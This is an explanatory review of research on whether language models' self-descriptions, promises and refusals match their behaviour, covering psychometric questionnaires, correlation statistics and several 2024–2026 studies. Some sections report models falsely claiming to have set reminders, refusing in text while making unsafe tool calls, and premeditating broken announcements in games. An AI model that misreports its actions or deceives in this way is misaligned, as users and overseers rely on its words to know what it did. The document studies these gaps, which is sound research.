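# What language models say about themselves and what they do

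## Background: trained models, personas and personality questionnaires

Large language models are computer programs that continue text. With suitable instructions, they also answer questions about themselves, including items from personality questionnaires written for people. A growing number of studies use these answers to measure what a model is like. The appeal is mostly practical. A questionnaire takes little effort, whereas finding out how a model acts takes many separate tests. If the answers predicted a model's behavior, people who vet models could save a great deal of work.

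What language models say about themselves does not always match what they do. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2026) put a short instruction before the task, telling models to be agreeable, supportive and compassionate. The models then rated themselves as far more agreeable, but when a user disagreed with their verdict on a moral dilemma, they gave way about as often as they had without the instruction. How surprising this is depends on how such an instruction works and on how well people's self-descriptions predict what they do.

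### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure then draws one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. So when a model answers "4" to a questionnaire item, the "4" is one draw from a distribution in which "3" and "5" usually had some probability too.

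The sampling temperature controls how much chance. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that only "4" and "5" are serious candidates and that "4" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 0.9 the model answers "4" about 75% of the time, at 0.5 about 88%, and at 0.2 more than 99%. A low temperature makes answers repeatable, and a high one spreads them out.

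In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by largely the same team, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) used these same three temperatures. They also varied the wording of the standing instructions and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. They wanted many slightly different sets of answers from one model, because correlations can't be calculated without variation.

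A model's only record of a conversation is the text of that conversation. If it rates itself as cautious and then plays a card game in the same conversation, the rating is part of the text it uses to compute its next move. In a new conversation, the model doesn't have the rating unless the software or the user supplies it again.

### Training and prompting

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The resulting base model continues a text in whatever voice the text suggests. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

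An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on examples of instructions and good replies. Developers usually add a stage in which people or other models judge which of two replies is better, and training then makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common version of this stage. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. It changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation.

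Han and colleagues found that this later training makes the personality a model reports on questionnaires more stable, more internally consistent and more socially desirable. Assistants probably describe themselves favorably partly because one stage of their training rewarded answers people like.

A prompt is the text that the model continues, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The system prompt is the part that a developer or operator places ahead of the user's messages, usually to give standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant". A persona instruction is text, in the system prompt or elsewhere, that tells the model what character or traits to have. It can be three adjectives, or a paragraph about a person's age, job and temperament. A model's default behaviour is what it does when nobody assigns it a persona. An instruction-tuned model already has the manner of an assistant,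 so its default behaviour is not neutral.

A persona instruction is part of the text, so it can influence everything the model writes afterwards, and one might expect the model's ratings and choices to change together. But the word "agreeable" in the instruction bears much more directly on a question about whether the model is agreeable than on whether to stick to "no" in a dilemma about a dying patient, where an agreeable person might reasonably go either way.

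### What a personality questionnaire measures

Most of this research uses the Big Five, a scheme that describes personality by five broad traits:

- openness: curiosity and a taste for new ideas
- conscientiousness: order, persistence and control of impulses
- extraversion: sociability and energy
- agreeableness: sympathy and willingness to cooperate
- neuroticism: proneness to worry and low moods

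Psychologists intend these traits to hold across situations, so the questionnaire items leave the situation out. Kocielnik and colleagues give the example "I see myself as someone who is cautious", which doesn't specify what the person is cautious about or when.

To give a model a questionnaire item, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the statement and a rating scale and asks for a single number. An invented item for agreeableness is "I see myself as someone who lets others have the last word." On a scale from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"), the model might answer "4". With a base model, the researcher has to phrase the request as an unfinished text, ending in words such as "My rating is", so that a number is the natural continuation.

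Questionnaires also contain reversed items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. If the next statement is "I see myself as someone who enjoys winning an argument" and the model answers "2", the researcher subtracts the answer from 6 and records a 4, because disagreeing with this statement counts towards agreeableness. The trait score is the average over all the items for that trait. Reversed items help to detect a respondent who agrees with everything, which is a risk with a system trained to be accommodating.

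When a person fills in a personality questionnaire, a psychologist takes their average rating as a sign of a lasting tendency. Making the same inference about a model needs separate justification. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared models' test responses with six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the responses fully met none of them. If they are right, a model's score does not measure personality in the human sense. The score could still predict the model's behaviour, even without agreement on what it measures, and researchers can test whether it does.

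### Correlation and regression

For personality research on people, *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, treats prediction of behaviour as the definitive test of a trait's usefulness. The usual index is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. For a set of cases, each with a self-rating *x* and a behaviour score *y*,

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² · Σ(*y* − ȳ)²],

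where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Each product in the top line is positive when a case lies above average on both measures or below average on both, and negative when it lies above on one and below on the other. The bottom line rescales the total so that units drop out. A value of +1 means that all the cases lie on a rising straight line, −1 that they lie on a falling one, and 0 that there is no straight-line relation at all. If a model gives the same rating in every run, the bottom line is zero and *r* does not exist.

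The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. This share is 4% for a correlation of 0.20 and 25% for a correlation of 0.50. Psychologists often use Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb that a correlation of 0.10 is small, 0.30 is medium and 0.50 is large.

A regression coefficient estimates how much the outcome differs, on average, when one predictor is one unit higher and the other predictors in the equation stay the same. Suppose a researcher predicts the percentage of dilemmas in which a model gives way to the user, and the coefficient for agreeableness is 6. Then one extra point on the five-point agreeableness scale goes with a percentage that is six points higher. Unlike a correlation, the coefficient depends on the units of the variables, so a coefficient of 6 in one study need not indicate a stronger relation than a coefficient of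 0.2 in another. Researchers often standardise the predictors first, so that one unit means one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are.

Researchers commonly use logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Its coefficients describe changes in the logarithm of the odds. A coefficient of 0 leaves the odds unchanged, 0.7 roughly doubles them, and 4 multiplies them by about 55.

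Both statistics usually come with a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true relation were zero. A small *p*-value does not mean the relation is large, because with enough data even a tiny correlation will produce one. Neither statistic establishes that the self-description caused the conduct, since something else may have caused both.

### How well people's words predict their deeds

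Social psychologists once took it for granted that attitudes guide action. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes how they lost that confidence. In the early 1930s Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, who received courteous service at virtually every hotel and restaurant. He then wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and almost all the replies were negative. The study's well-known flaw is that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. Stephen Corey avoided this flaw in 1937 by measuring college students' attitudes to cheating and then letting the same students mark their own tests. He found virtually no correlation between their attitudes and how much they cheated. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of such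 studies and found correlations "rarely above .30", with many near zero.

Ajzen and colleagues attribute the early failures largely to a mismatch in generality between the attitudes measured and the behaviour predicted. A general attitude predicts a pattern of behaviour over many occasions fairly well, but it predicts a single act badly. Predicting a single act requires asking about that act. Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior does this. It derives a person's intention to do a specific thing from their attitude to doing it, the social pressure they perceive, and how much control they feel they have over it. Intention and perceived control together then predict the act.

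Intentions predict specific behaviours considerably better than broad traits do. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, pooled 185 independent studies published up to the end of 1997. Across the 48 tests that related intention to later behaviour, the average correlation was 0.47. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, a later meta-analysis, found 0.45 from 60 correlations. For broad traits, Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual ceiling at about 0.20 when the outcome is a specific behaviour. That is a strict reading of the literature, since Walter Mischel, whose book *Personality and Assessment* (1968) made the low figure famous, wrote of correlations between 0.20 and 0.30, and later writers raised the limit to 0.40.

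If both measures follow a bell curve, a person in the upper half on a trait that correlates 0.20 with an act has about a 56% chance of also being in the upper half on the act. For an intention that correlates 0.47 with the act, the chance is about 66%. A stated intention therefore predicts the act better than a personality score does, but the prediction is still wrong about a third of the time.

The 0.47 figure is probably somewhat too high as a standard for models, because many of the studies behind it measured behaviour by asking people later what they had done. Armitage and Conner found that intention and perceived control together correlated 0.55 with self-reported behaviour and 0.44 with behaviour that was observed or taken from records. Part of the difference may come from wording, since a question about past behaviour can resemble the question about intention more closely than an outside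 measurement can. Tests on models mostly score the choice itself, so 0.44 is the fairer comparison.

A second mismatch is that the human correlations compare different people, while Kocielnik and colleagues compute theirs within one model, across settings such as temperature and system prompt. A model could match the human figure because its ratings and choices both respond to the same change of prompt, whereas a psychologist would attribute a conscientious person's punctuality to a personality trait.

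What people say about themselves also differs from what they do, so a gap alone does not distinguish models from people. A correlation of 0.20 between agreeableness scores and giving way to others would be unremarkable in human subjects. It is still unclear how far models differ from people in this respect, and why.

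## What counts as self-presentation, behaviour and a dissociation between them

When Richard LaPiere compared hotels' letters with how they had received his companions, statements and behaviour were easy to tell apart. A language model, however, produces only text. Its claim to be cautious and its cautious bet are both strings of tokens, generated in the same way by the same network. Even to book a flight, a model only writes a line in a fixed format, known as a tool call, which ordinary software reads and carries out. The difference between saying and doing therefore has to come from what the text is used for and what happens because of it.

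Self-presentation is everything a model's language conveys about what the model is like, including its ratings of itself, its tone and what it says in character. A behavioural task scores what the model chooses or does, without asking it to describe itself. Outputs can be sorted by whether they would still have their effect if nobody believed them. A tool call that deletes a file would, since it works even if nobody reads it, but a self-rating of 4 for caution would not, because all it does is inform whoever reads it. Most outputs that researchers study fall between these two.

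### From statement to action

A trait rating is the purest example of a self-description. It is so general that a model can rate itself as cautious and then do almost anything without contradicting that rating.

Tone conveys character without stating it, and it is hard to classify. The same feature of a text can be self-presentation for one research question and behaviour for another. If a researcher asks whether a model that hedges a lot also makes safe bets, the hedging is self-presentation. But if a model has rated itself as concise, the length of its answers is the behaviour that the rating describes.

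A model's forecast of its own conduct is more useful than a trait rating because it can be plainly wrong, but it is still self-presentation rather than behaviour. One item that Kocielnik and colleagues use reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", and a few rounds of the game will show whether that was true. In one of the tests in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked a model to estimate how often it would abandon a correct answer in a given exam subject when the user objected, and compared the estimate with the rate they had measured.

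In an imagined scenario, the model has to choose one option over another. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) first asked models whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then put the model in control of a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else, and asked for A or B. The model is now making a choice rather than describing itself, but the choice has no consequences. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) add consequences. They stop a short story or script partway through and let models play the characters from there, while another model works out what each action leads to, so a character who makes a threat faces the result. A judge model rates each important choice on a five-step scale from yielding, through holding, pressing and opposing, to crossing a line by means such as force or deceit. This measures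 how far the character goes, regardless of how it talks, but all the consequences are fictional.

Games with payoffs score each move by a fixed rule, so a researcher can calculate what a move gained or lost. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six such games. In one, diners split a bill equally and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. The researchers assigned every player a public announcement and then let the model choose its real move in private. On average, the move differed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The payoffs were numbers in a prompt and left no model better off, so it is an assumption that they work as incentives.

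Tool use is the clearest case of action, because software carries out the call without anyone having to believe what the model wrote. Researchers usually test models with mock tools that return prepared results, so the calls do no real damage. They count these calls as actions because the same output would have had a real effect with a live tool. This is reasonable if the model behaves the same way with live tools, which a test with mock tools can't establish.

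Items later in this order don't necessarily have larger effects. Bad medical advice in a chat can do far more harm, if someone believes it, than a tool call that looks up the weather.

### Promises and refusals

People treat a promise as an act as well as a statement about the future, because someone else will rely on it. The philosopher John Searle held that a promise presupposes that the speaker can keep it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply this condition to chatbots. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it may say "I'll remind you tomorrow", but it will not run tomorrow unless the user writes again. They call this an empty commitment. It differs from a broken promise because anyone who knows the chatbot's tools can see at once that nothing will carry it out.

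If the chatbot has a reminder tool and calls it in the same turn, that call backs the promise. If it doesn't call the tool, it has made a promise it could have kept but hasn't set the reminder. It may also falsely report an action by writing "Reminder set" when it hasn't set one. Across 293 requests, four small open-weight models made one of these errors in 45.9% of their responses when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. The figure was 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, though it also judged its own replies. All five models sometimes made a promise they could have kept but didn't call the tool.

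A model can say "I'll remind you" with or without making a tool call, so the wording doesn't show whether the sentence is an act. If a call sets the reminder, the sentence describes that call; otherwise it is a forecast, and usually a false one. The sentence itself can still affect what the user does, since someone who believes it may not set an alarm.

Whether a promise guides the model's later behaviour is a separate question. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models and those that reason before answering dropped a promise when anyone told them directly that they could. A user can therefore learn little from a promise about what the model will treat as a reason to drop it.

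Whether a refusal counts as behaviour or self-presentation depends on the setting. In a plain chat, "I can't help with that" is behaviour, because the model could only have helped by writing text and it has withheld that text. When the model has tools, the same sentence only describes what it is doing, and the description can be false. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found cases in all six models they tested where the written reply refused a request but the tool calls carried it out. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) concludes that a written refusal "cannot certify that the call was withheld", although in some models training on plain-text refusals also reduced harmful calls.

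*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five models matched versions of harmful requests, with and without tools, in separate conversations. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary version with tools. This is weaker evidence of a dissociation than a refusal and an unsafe tool call in the same reply. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

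### Three findings under one name

Researchers use "dissociation" for at least three results, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

A prediction failure occurs when self-reports don't predict which models, or which settings of one model, will show more of the behaviour. The usual evidence is a correlation near zero, but a correlation can also be low because the measure of behaviour is noisy. Even a perfect predictor can't have a correlation with a noisy measure above the square root of that measure's reliability, the share of its variation that is not noise. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) takes this into account. Human ratings of the models' behaviour had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, which capped the possible correlations at about 0.55 to 0.78. Self-reports correlated 0.09 with those ratings, so noise is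 a poor explanation for the low correlation. A computer can measure wordiness by counting words, and self-reports correlated 0.12 with that count. That estimate is imprecise because there were only 25 models, and its confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 0.47.

In a level difference, reports are too high or too low on average. If *ŷ*ᵢ is the rate a model predicts for itself in condition *i* and *y*ᵢ is the measured rate, the average error over *C* conditions is

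bias = (1/*C*) Σᵢ (*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ).

Blandfort and Pawar report bias separately from correlation. When their models had only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04 and the bias was −0.19. The models were therefore poor at telling conditions apart, and they underestimated their own rates by an average of 19 percentage points.

A level difference makes sense only if both measures have the same units. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that all 25 models rated themselves below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, while most of them leaned towards the impulsive option in more than half of the scenarios. Nobody has established what percentage of impulsive choices a rating of 3 should correspond to, so these results may not contradict each other. The same study's finding that ratings often failed to rank the models correctly is more convincing,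 because a ranking needs no common unit.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give an example where the order is largely right but the level is wrong, though the models report on the world, not themselves. They gave models the same decision in different forms. A model might be told to act if the probability of an event was above one third, told to treat missing the event as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. All three imply the same cut-off, 1/(2 + 1). Weaker models still acted more often when they found the event more likely, but often needed a higher probability when the decision was a bet.

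The third result is a one-sided effect, in which an intervention changes a model's self-reports but not its behaviour, or the reverse. The agreeable persona in *The Personality Illusion* is the standard example. Showing a one-sided effect requires a comparison between two conditions, and a correlation within either condition is not enough.

"Dissociation" is a good term for prediction failures and one-sided effects but a poor one for a level difference, because two measures that rise and fall together are still closely connected, even if one is always too high.

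### An invented example

Suppose two models play a game in which they can stake up to 60 chips. Staking all 60 scores 1 for caution, and every 10 chips fewer adds a point, so staking nothing scores 7. Before playing, each model rates its own caution on the same scale. A researcher runs both models under four settings, and they happen to make the same bets.

| Setting | Chips staked by both models | Caution shown by the stake | Model A's rating | Model B's rating |
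|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Model A rates its caution one point too high in every setting, but its ratings have a correlation of 1 with the caution of its bets. Model B's average rating equals the average caution of its bets, 2.5, but the correlation is 0. Anyone who checked only the averages would prefer Model B, even though its ratings don't help predict in which settings it will bet more cautiously.

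The researcher now adds the persona instruction "You are a very careful player" to every setting. Model A's ratings rise by two points, to 4, 5, 6 and 7, but its bets don't change. Model B's ratings also rise by two points, and it stakes 20 chips fewer each time, which raises its caution by the same amount. The persona therefore changes only the ratings in Model A, even though that model's ratings predict its bets, and it changes ratings and bets together in Model B, where the ratings don't predict the bets.

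With the persona, the correlation for Model A is still 1, because its four ratings are still in the same order as its bets. If the researcher pools all eight results, with and without the persona, the correlation falls to about 0.75. The level difference grows from one point to three, so someone who had learned to subtract one point from Model A's ratings would now be wrong by two. If the persona had also made Model A's bets two points more careful, the level difference would have stayed at one point and there would have been no one-sided effect.

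### Double dissociation

A one-sided effect does not show that self-reports and behaviour have separate causes. Suppose that a single level of caution inside a model determines both how cautious it rates itself and how it bets. Its rating goes up by a point for every unit of caution, but its bets, a less sensitive measure, change only after a rise of three units. A persona that adds two units will then change the rating but not the bets.

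Neuropsychologists face this problem when a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another, since the impaired ability may be the more fragile one. They look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, and the two cases together are called a double dissociation. A double dissociation in a model would require a second intervention that changes behaviour while reports stay fixed. That can't happen in the case just described, because any rise in caution large enough to change the bets would already have raised the rating by three points.

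Model A, for example, stakes 40 chips in setting 3 without the persona and 60 in setting 1 with the persona, but rates itself 4 both times. It is hard to see how one level of caution could produce both results.

A self-report that stays fixed when a model's behaviour changes is informative only if something else can change the report. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to users 0% of the time in every exam subject. A report like that would stay the same under any intervention on the model's behaviour, so its stability would not be evidence of a dissociation. A researcher would first have to show that some other change, such as giving the model a persona, shifts the report.

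The same study comes close to showing the missing half of a double dissociation, a change in behaviour without a change in self-report. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour changed that behaviour, and a tuned model "partly describes the model it used to be". But the training also changed what the models reported about themselves.

### Deception, explanation, wording and self-knowledge

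Deception means knowingly misleading someone, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and a mismatch between what a model says and what it does can arise without it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* calls every departure from an announcement a lie, but the experimenters had chosen the announcements. When most of the models broke them, their written reasoning usually showed no sign that they were aware of doing so.

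*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of repeated games, is better suited to finding deception because the models made their own announcements. In each round a model wrote a private plan, announced a move, then played. The researchers classed a deception as premeditated if the plan already contained the move that broke the announcement. In the games where models broke their word most, more than 90% of the breaches were premeditated, against 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a lower payoff. The researchers warn that the private plan is also generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at its move. The plan is another self-report, though the other players don't see it. Broken announcements also don't always do harm. In the restaurant game, groups of Llama-4-Maverick players kept announcing the expensive dish and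 ordering the cheap one, which left them all better off than if they had kept their word.

An unfaithful explanation misstates why a model gave a particular answer. Suppose Model A stakes 40 chips and says it did so because the odds are poor, but it would have staked 50 if the number 40 hadn't appeared earlier in the prompt. The explanation is false, but Model A's rating of its own caution may still predict most of its bets. Likewise, a true explanation of one bet doesn't make a model's general description of itself accurate.

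Sensitivity to wording can look like a dissociation because a question about oneself and a behavioural task never have the same wording. Gu and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt often reversed a model's choice. Before attributing a mismatch to a gap between saying and doing, a researcher needs to know how much the answers vary when only the wording of the self-report changes, or only the wording of the task. Gu and colleagues rephrased each general question ten times, but some of their scenarios change more than the wording. In one version the swerving car hits two people instead of one, and a model can accept one death to save five but hesitate at two without contradicting itself. Some of their general questions also aren't self-reports. One asks whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario the model plays a man called Peter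 who chooses between two women, so a mismatch is between a belief about people and a choice made in character.

A model that lacks self-knowledge, meaning special information about its own tendencies, can still report them correctly. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, the models' predictions about themselves correlated 0.24 with their measured behaviour, and their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated 0.28 with it. General knowledge of how AI systems behave is enough to explain a match of that size. A model can also have accurate information about itself and misstate it.

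A model can be wrong about the world while its words and choices agree. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test that separates honest error from reports that leave out what the model acts on. Take all the patients to whom a model gives a 20% chance of having a disease. If that figure reflects all the information behind the model's decisions, it should order a scan equally often for those who turn out to be ill and those who turn out to be healthy. If it orders scans more often for the ill, its decisions draw on information that the 20% leaves out. The researchers found such discrepancies in models' medical decisions, though they were small for the strongest models. A model that says 20% when the true figure is 60% still passes the test if it acts as someone who believed 20% would.

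## Do self-reported traits predict what a model does?

The main finding of *The Personality Illusion* is that a model's self-ratings were little help in predicting what it would do. For this part of their work, Han and colleagues gave the models no persona. They measured the Big Five and self-regulation, the ability to manage one's thoughts, feelings and actions in pursuit of a goal. They also compared self-reports before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, because a self-description has to be fairly stable before it can predict anything.

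### What training does to self-reports

The base models' ratings varied a good deal from run to run. After instruction tuning, the ratings were steadier and generally higher for openness, agreeableness and self-regulation and lower for neuroticism. Ratings for different traits were also more closely related. Tuned models that rated themselves higher on self-regulation also tended to rate themselves higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism. Human answers show much the same pattern.

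These shifts could come from a personality taking shape, or simply from a greater tendency to give flattering answers, since all of them are towards the answer that makes a better impression. If one system prompt makes flattering answers slightly more likely than another does, the model's ratings go up for five of the traits and down for neuroticism. The six traits then correlate across prompts even if nothing else about the model has changed.

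Psychologists call it socially desirable responding when people choose answers that make them look good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reported the same bias in language models. Models typically score unusually high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Reversed items don't correct for this. A model that agrees with "I am considerate" because that is the attractive answer will disagree with "I am often rude" for the same reason, and both answers raise its agreeableness score.

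### Four tasks and five scores

The first behavioural task is a version of the Columbia Card Task, a gambling game from psychology. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards, including how many are good, how many are bad and what each kind is worth. A good card adds points, while a bad card subtracts points and ends the game. The model chooses in advance how many cards to turn over, and a higher number counts as more risk-taking.

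However, the prompt also tells the model to maximise its points, and the best number can be calculated. Suppose one bad card loses 250 points and the good cards earn 10 each. Each of the first six cards then raises the expected total, the seventh leaves it unchanged, and every later card lowers it. A model that can work this out should answer six or seven however bold it is, and a model that can't is guessing. Some of the variation in this score therefore probably reflects skill at arithmetic rather than attitude to risk.

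The second task adapts the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. The model receives a list of words such as "peace", "violence", "joy" and "hostile" and writes one of two group names, for example Black or White, after each. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. The list's purpose is easy to recognise, so socially desirable responding may affect this task as well as the questionnaires.

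In the third task, the model answers a question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. A second prompt repeats the question and the answer and asks for the rating again. One score measures how far the model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and the other measures how far its two ratings disagree. The second score is weak evidence about behaviour because it compares one self-report with another.

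The last task measures sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then gets the same dilemma from a user who prefers the opposite answer, and the score is how often it switches. The model would sometimes switch even without this pressure. If it answers "yes" to a dilemma 60% of the time, two of its answers will differ 48% of the time by chance.

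Han and colleagues took the expected direction of each relation from research on people:

| Score | Traits expected to raise it | Traits expected to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Cards turned over | openness, extraversion | conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Stereotyped word pairings | extraversion, neuroticism | openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Overconfidence | extraversion, neuroticism | openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
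| Disagreement between confidence ratings | neuroticism | openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Switching to the user's side | extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, self-regulation | openness |

Research on people does not clearly establish how neuroticism should relate to behavior in the card game, or how conscientiousness should relate to sycophancy. The other 28 relations have a clear expected direction.

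### About half the relations run the wrong way

The conference summary lists 18 models, but the prediction results come from 12 instruction-tuned ones. None of them was a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. The researchers ran each model 27 times per condition, with small changes to settings such as the sampling temperature and the system prompt. The three system prompts were an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". The researchers then used regression to relate each trait to each score.

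About 24% of the relations were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, about what chance would give. The share was highest for agreeableness (75%) and lowest for neuroticism (30%), but both figures are based on fewer than 20 relations, so the ranking of traits is uncertain.

In the larger models, a higher self-rating for agreeableness went with more switching to the user's side, as expected (a coefficient of 6.6), while in the smaller models it went with less (−10.5). Both results were significant, but the coefficient for all the models together was 0.9, which was not significantly different from zero. Across all the models, higher self-rated neuroticism went with less switching, the opposite of what was expected.

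Qwen3 235B, one of the largest models tested, matched the human direction in 82% of its relations, and no other model was clearly above chance. If that is 23 of the 28 relations, chance alone would produce a result at least that high only about once in 2,000 attempts. But this estimate assumes the relations are independent, and they are not, because the traits tend to move together after instruction tuning.

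In an extreme case, a single tendency to give flattering answers would drive all six ratings. If runs with more flattering answers then happened to show less stereotyping, less overconfidence and less disagreement between confidence ratings, the model would get at least 20 of the 28 matches in the table above, and possibly 22, whatever happened in the other two tasks. All three would go that way by chance one time in eight, so one or two of 12 models should score that high by luck. Real ratings aren't perfectly correlated, and Han and colleagues allowed for some dependence by also resampling whole traits or whole tasks when they calculated their margins of error. Even so, with only five scores, one model at 82% is weak evidence that very large models have traits that guide their behaviour.

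### Can 27 runs stand in for 27 people?

People differ widely in agreeableness and conformity, but runs of one model that differ only in temperature or a bland instruction may show very little variation to correlate. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reports that, without personas, answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 varied too little for the planned analysis, even at higher temperatures.

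A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose every relation within a model had a true correlation of 0.20, which is ordinary for a broad trait and a specific behaviour in people, and the 27 runs were independent. About 17% of the relations would then be significant, and about 84% would have the expected sign. If the ratings varied only a third as much as people's do, the correlation would shrink to about 0.07. About 6% of the relations would then be significant and 63% would have the expected sign, but only about one in six of the significant results would have the wrong sign.

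Low variation can therefore hide a real relation, but it can't easily explain why 24% of the relations were significant and nearly half of those were reversed. The runs are probably not independent, because many share one of only three system prompts. If "Respond to instructions" lowers a model's agreeableness rating and also changes how it interprets a dilemma, all the runs with that prompt shift together, and the relation can look significant in either direction. A regression can allow for such groups, but three prompts are too few to do this well. If this explanation is right, the reversed relations are mostly side effects of the prompts' wording and are weak evidence about whether the model's traits match its behaviour.

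Han and colleagues partly address the shortage of variation. They marked the cases in which a model's ratings hardly varied, and in a later experiment they used personas to change the ratings a great deal. They also considered the objection that these questionnaires and tasks appear in models' training data. They reply that exposure alone does not teach a model to connect what it knows about personality with how it behaves. Exposure would also be an odd explanation for a low match between ratings and behavior, since a model that had learned how agreeable people behave could use that knowledge in both the questionnaires and the tasks.

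Counting signs is a crude way to score the match because a coefficient barely above zero counts as much as a large one. A model could match every expected direction even if its self-reported traits barely predicted its behavior. The human standard is also uneven. For the link between agreeableness and sycophancy, the paper cites a study of agreeableness and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, and several studies of how job applicants try to impress interviewers. None of these studies examines anything close to changing one's verdict on a dilemma because a stranger disagrees. Kocielnik and colleagues also accept that the human links are weak.

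The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that, for these 12 models, a change in trait ratings from one ordinary setting to another does not usefully predict how a model's choices will change. Testing whether ratings can distinguish one model from another requires comparing models.

### Matching each statement to a situation

An earlier study, *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2024), avoided some of the vagueness of trait scores by pairing each questionnaire statement with a concrete situation. Sixteen volunteers wrote situations from their own lives for 180 statements. Each situation offered two actions, one that fitted the statement and one that contradicted it. A model first rated the statement on a seven-point scale and later rated which action applied to it.

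Only five of the original 12 models gave answers reliable enough to analyse. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings, which measures how similarly they order the items, averaged 0.22 for the models and 0.78 for 16 people. The two ratings were within one point of each other for 57% of pairs in models and 85% in people. Random answers on a seven-point scale would reach 39%, so the weaker models, at around 50%, were not far above guessing.

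GPT-4 did much better than the other four. Its rank correlation was 0.56, and the two answers were within a point of each other in 79% of its pairs, compared with 74% for the least consistent person. The average therefore reflects the weakness of some 2023 models as much as it reflects models in general. Another limitation is that the "actions" were ratings of imagined situations, which are closer to a second questionnaire than to behaviour. A model could describe itself consistently in both and still act differently.

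### Comparing one model with another

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models, treating each as one individual. It used established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each with a task that people might give a chatbot. This answers two of the objections to the card game and the word lists, because different models vary more than one model does under different settings, and the tasks don't resemble psychological tests.

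To measure sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, then counted gender-stereotyped words. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, then scored how much better off the areas recommended to white users were than those recommended to Black users. To measure morality, they had the models give advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured values such as care, fairness or respect for authority.

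The questionnaire scores agreed with each other roughly as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But none of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. Their correlations with the tasks were at best weakly positive, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models that behaved worse tended to look better on the questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but give more unequal housing advice.

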